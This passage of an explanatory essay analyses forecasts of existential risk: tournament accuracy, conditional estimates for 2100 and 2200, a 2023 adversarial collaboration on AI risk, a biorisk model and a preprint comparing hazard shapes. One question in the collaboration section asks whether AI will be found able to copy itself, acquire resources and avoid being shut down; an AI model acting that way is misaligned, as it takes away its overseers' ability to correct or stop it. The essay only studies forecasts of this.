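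The near-term forecasts are now open to checking. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, researchers scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Participants had underestimated progress in AI on all four of the benchmarks they were asked about:

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
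| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

People who underestimated how fast AI would develop may also have expected its dangers too late. Moving the superforecasters' curve for extinction from AI 20 years earlier raises the probability by 2050 from 0.03% to about 0.17%, the value the original curve implies for 2070. Their long-run estimate need not change, because the transition to advanced AI can carry the same risk whether it comes early or late. Faster progress would raise the long-run risk only if it left less time to make the transition safe.

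So far, the accuracy scores give little reason to trust the experts' estimates for 2100 over the superforecasters', or the reverse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, and that neither beat a simple rule that extended current trends. Participants' accuracy also had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. Their errors went in both directions. The experts, who gave higher risk estimates, were less wrong about AI, but both groups expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and the experts' error on that question was larger.

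### Asking about 2200

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070 and to estimate the chance of extinction by 2100 and by 2200. AGI here meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or AI with a comparably large effect on the world. The superforecasters' median estimates were 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, and the experts' were 6% and 7%.

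For the 22nd century alone, given survival to its start, the risks are

(3% − 1%)/99% ≈ 2.0% for the superforecasters

(7% − 6%)/94% ≈ 1.1% for the experts

The experts' estimate of the risk up to 2100 is six times the superforecasters', but the superforecasters see more risk in the century after that. The experts place most of the risk soon after AGI arrives, whereas the superforecasters place two-thirds of their estimated risk by 2200 in the years after 2100.

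The reversal depends on small differences between rounded numbers, and only 23 experts answered. In another version, participants assumed a year of economic growth above 15% by 2070 instead of assuming AGI. The experts then gave 3% and 5%, and the superforecasters again gave 1% and 3%, so both groups put the risk in the 22nd century at about 2%. It seems safe to say that the groups disagree much less about the 22nd century than about the 21st, but not that the superforecasters are more worried about the 22nd.

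These estimates are also conditional. Someone who doubts that AGI will arrive by 2070 may expect a different risk in the 22nd century, because the dangerous transition might happen then.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The institute next brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at the funder, Open Philanthropy, and by people in the effective altruism community.

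Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments, which was that policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

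The participants also estimated the probability of a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The ratio between the two groups' medians was 4 to 3, down from more than 160 to 1.

If both groups had simply expected the same annual risk from AI to continue, their estimates would have moved apart in percentage points. Extending the 2100 figures at a constant rate gives:

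| Group | By 2100 | Over 1,000 years at the same rate | What they gave for the wider set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.12% | 1.5% | 30% |
| Concerned | 20% | 94% | 40% |

So it looks as though the sceptics expect the risk to rise and the concerned group expects it to fall. But the last column covers a different event. The wider set has three parts:

- AI causes human extinction, whether intentionally, unintentionally or because people misuse it.
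- AI with goals that conflict with human interests reduces the population by half.
- AI lowers average human well-being below 4 out of 10, through conflicting goals, accidents or misuse.

The wider definition strengthens the conclusion for the concerned group. If the group gives 40% to a set of outcomes that includes existential catastrophe, it can give at most 40% to existential catastrophe itself over the same period. That is far below 94%, so the group can't believe in a constant rate.

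This argument works only if the wider set includes every existential catastrophe. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which either the population stays below 1 million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Extinction is in the wider set. A fall to 1 million people is also included if AI with conflicting goals causes it, since that is far more than a halving. A collapse caused by people misusing AI is not on the list, unless it also makes the survivors miserable. An economic collapse in which most people survive is not on the list either, but $1 trillion shared among 4 billion people is $250 each per year, and they would probably rate their lives below 4 out of 10.

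The overlap is therefore nearly complete. The concerned group's answers could fit a constant rate only if the group gave a probability of at least 54% to the few collapses not on the list, which isn't plausible.

We can also estimate how far their rate must fall. If existential catastrophe has a probability of 20% by 2100 and at most 40% over a thousand years, the later risk is at most

(40% − 20%)/80% = 25%

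Over about 920 years, this averages at most 0.03% per year, compared with 0.29% before 2100, so the annual risk would fall at least ninefold. The fall may be larger, because some of the 40% presumably covers futures in which people survive but live badly.

The wider definition weakens the conclusion for the sceptics, because their 30% might be almost entirely for misery or a smaller population. In that case, they could expect the annual risk of existential catastrophe to stay the same, or even to fall. A constant annual risk would give a total of 1.5%, which is a twentieth of their 30%. If they assign more than that to extinction or unrecoverable collapse, they expect the annual risk to rise. This seems likely, but the two medians aren't enough to prove it.

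Other answers support the same reading. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the concerned group put most of its probability for the wider set before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years. If the sceptics had spread theirs perfectly evenly, their 30% would imply a 2.7% risk of the wider set by 2100, more than 20 times what they gave for existential catastrophe.

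Participants also estimated when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Yet both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important kinds of thinking by 2100. The sceptics therefore seem to expect about 350 years to pass between AI being able to do most mental work and AI becoming the main force. Some argued that physical abilities would matter too, or that a long tail of tasks would still need humans. The institute says it needs more research to explain the gap.

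The disagreement over 2100 is therefore partly about *when* AI will become dangerous. Evidence from the next few years may not settle it. The participants searched for questions with answers by 2030 that would bring the two sides together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, the participants expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap by only about 1.2 points.

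Each group had 11 people, chosen because they disagreed, so the medians don't represent experts or superforecasters in general. Many participants also said they weren't confident in their predictions about distant events. The results are better evidence that people can disagree about this century and still agree about the long run than they are of how large the long-run risk is.

### From forecasts to a constant rate

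Researchers who need a risk estimate for every future year have to add assumptions to such forecasts. Clancy asked whether faster scientific progress does more good than harm, given that it might also make deadly viruses easier to engineer. He estimated the size of that danger mainly from the tournament's forecasts.

He started with forecasts of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity, and converted them into annual risks for each interval:

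| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Annual risk to 2030 | Annual risk, 2030–2050 | Annual risk after 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% | 0.18% | 0.35% | 0.05% |

The experts' rate nearly doubles and then falls to a seventh of its peak. Clancy considers this weak evidence for a time of perils, because there were only 14 biosecurity experts and most of the changes are much smaller than the disagreement among forecasters.

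The forecasts for natural pandemics are another reason for caution, because the experts' annual risk also rises there, from 0.14% to 0.21%, and then falls to 0.07%. The natural hazard itself is unlikely to increase in 2030 and decrease in 2050. Better medicine could explain the fall, but not the earlier rise. Part of the rise and fall in the experts' forecasts may therefore come from how they answered questions about different dates.

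In his main model, Clancy replaced the hump with a constant level of risk that jumps to a higher constant level once dangerous biotechnology becomes widely available. Before fitting this shape to the forecasts, he had to account for a possible radical change, such as an economic transformation by AI or a collapse of civilization. A forecaster might give a low pandemic risk for 2100 only because they expect such a change to come first. Clancy estimated the chance of such a change from the tournament's forecasts of extinction and very fast economic growth, and raised the pandemic forecasts accordingly.

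Many combinations of a starting date and two risk levels fit the adjusted forecasts. He chose combinations in which the dangerous period was fairly severe but not implausibly short, which put its start around 2037 or 2038. He also assumed that before then nobody could create a virus capable of causing extinction. On these assumptions, the annual risk of extinction from an engineered virus jumps from zero to 0.0002% for the superforecasters and 0.0228% for the experts.

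It is tempting to extend the experts' rate over a thousand years, which gives a risk of about 20%. But Clancy's rate applies only until the world changes radically, and he assumes a 2% chance of that every year. When two events each have a constant rate, and whichever comes first ends the period, the chance that extinction comes first is

h/(h + k)

where h is the annual risk of extinction and k is the annual chance of the other change. With h = 0.0228% and k = 2%, this is only 1.1%.

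The 2% is uncertain. Clancy calculated values between 0.05% and 0.7% from the tournament, and noted that their geometric mean, about 0.2%, would give the present kind of world an even chance of lasting another 350 years. He doubted that anyone should extend forecasts for 2100 that far, and chose a higher figure based on other predictions about AI. With k = 0.2%, the chance that extinction comes first rises to about 10%. The same extinction rate can therefore give a total of 1%, 10% or 20%, depending on how long the dangerous period lasts. The world after the change could have dangers of its own, which Clancy's model doesn't cover, so none of these totals is a long-run risk.

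### Several shapes for the same forecasts

A 2026 preprint by Alfredo Sepulveda-Jimenez estimates the probability that civilization suffers an unrecoverable collapse within a thousand years, under different assumptions about how the risk changes over time. He calls the question "deliberately ill-posed" because the answer depends mostly on which assumption is chosen. The preprint has not been peer reviewed.

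One of his three models is a time of perils. Another is a continuous-time Markov chain, in which the world moves between several states at set rates. A simple version might have a dangerous state, a safe state and a collapsed state that the world can't leave. Clancy's calculation has the same structure, with a radical change in place of the safe state. *Existential Risk Modelling with Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, a forum post that builds such a model from Ord's estimates, notes that insurers and epidemiologists often use this method. In Sepulveda-Jimenez's version, the collapse can come from any of several competing causes. The model gives a probability for every date, not only a final total.

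In his causal model, the hazard depends on how technological capability and governance develop, rather than being a fixed function of time. Neither can be measured directly, so their paths have to be inferred. One would expect the hazard to rise if capability grows faster than governance improves, and to fall if governance catches up.

To fit the models, he starts with a range of plausible values for each rate, linked so that a high value for one makes high values for the others more likely. Only the natural background rate has firm evidence behind it, a bound from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. He then updates the ranges using the tournament's forecasts of extinction by 2100.

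The median thousand-year risk ranges from about 1% to about 49% across models. Sepulveda-Jimenez reports that this spread is wider than the uncertainty within any one model and comes almost entirely from the choice of model structure. He concludes that a single figure for long-run existential risk mainly reflects the structure its author assumed.

The 1% is for a case he labels "post-alignment", apparently one in which people have already solved the problem of giving AI the right goals. The 49% comes from the causal model without any such intervention. If that reading is right, part of the gap arises because the first estimate is conditional and the second is not, and the estimates of two people who disagreed only about the shape of the hazard might be closer together.

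He also finds that the forecasts hardly change the results. The tournament's participants estimated the probability of extinction, whereas his models estimate the probability of unrecoverable collapse, and nobody knows how many times more likely collapse is. When he adds an unknown factor to connect the two, the updated ranges are almost the same as the original ones. If the factor could be 1 or 10, a 1% forecast for extinction is compatible with a 1% or a 10% risk of collapse, so the forecasts can't determine the rates.

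Even a perfect match between the events would leave the shape after 2100 open. Here are four ways to continue the superforecasters' medians for extinction from all causes. Each passes through their figures for 2030, 2050 and 2100:

| Annual risk after 2100 | Risk over 1,000 years |
|---|---|
| Drops to zero | 1.0% |
| Starts at 0.0141% and halves every century | 3.7% |
| Stays at 0.0141% | 13.1% |
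| Starts at 0.0141% and doubles every century | over 99.9% |
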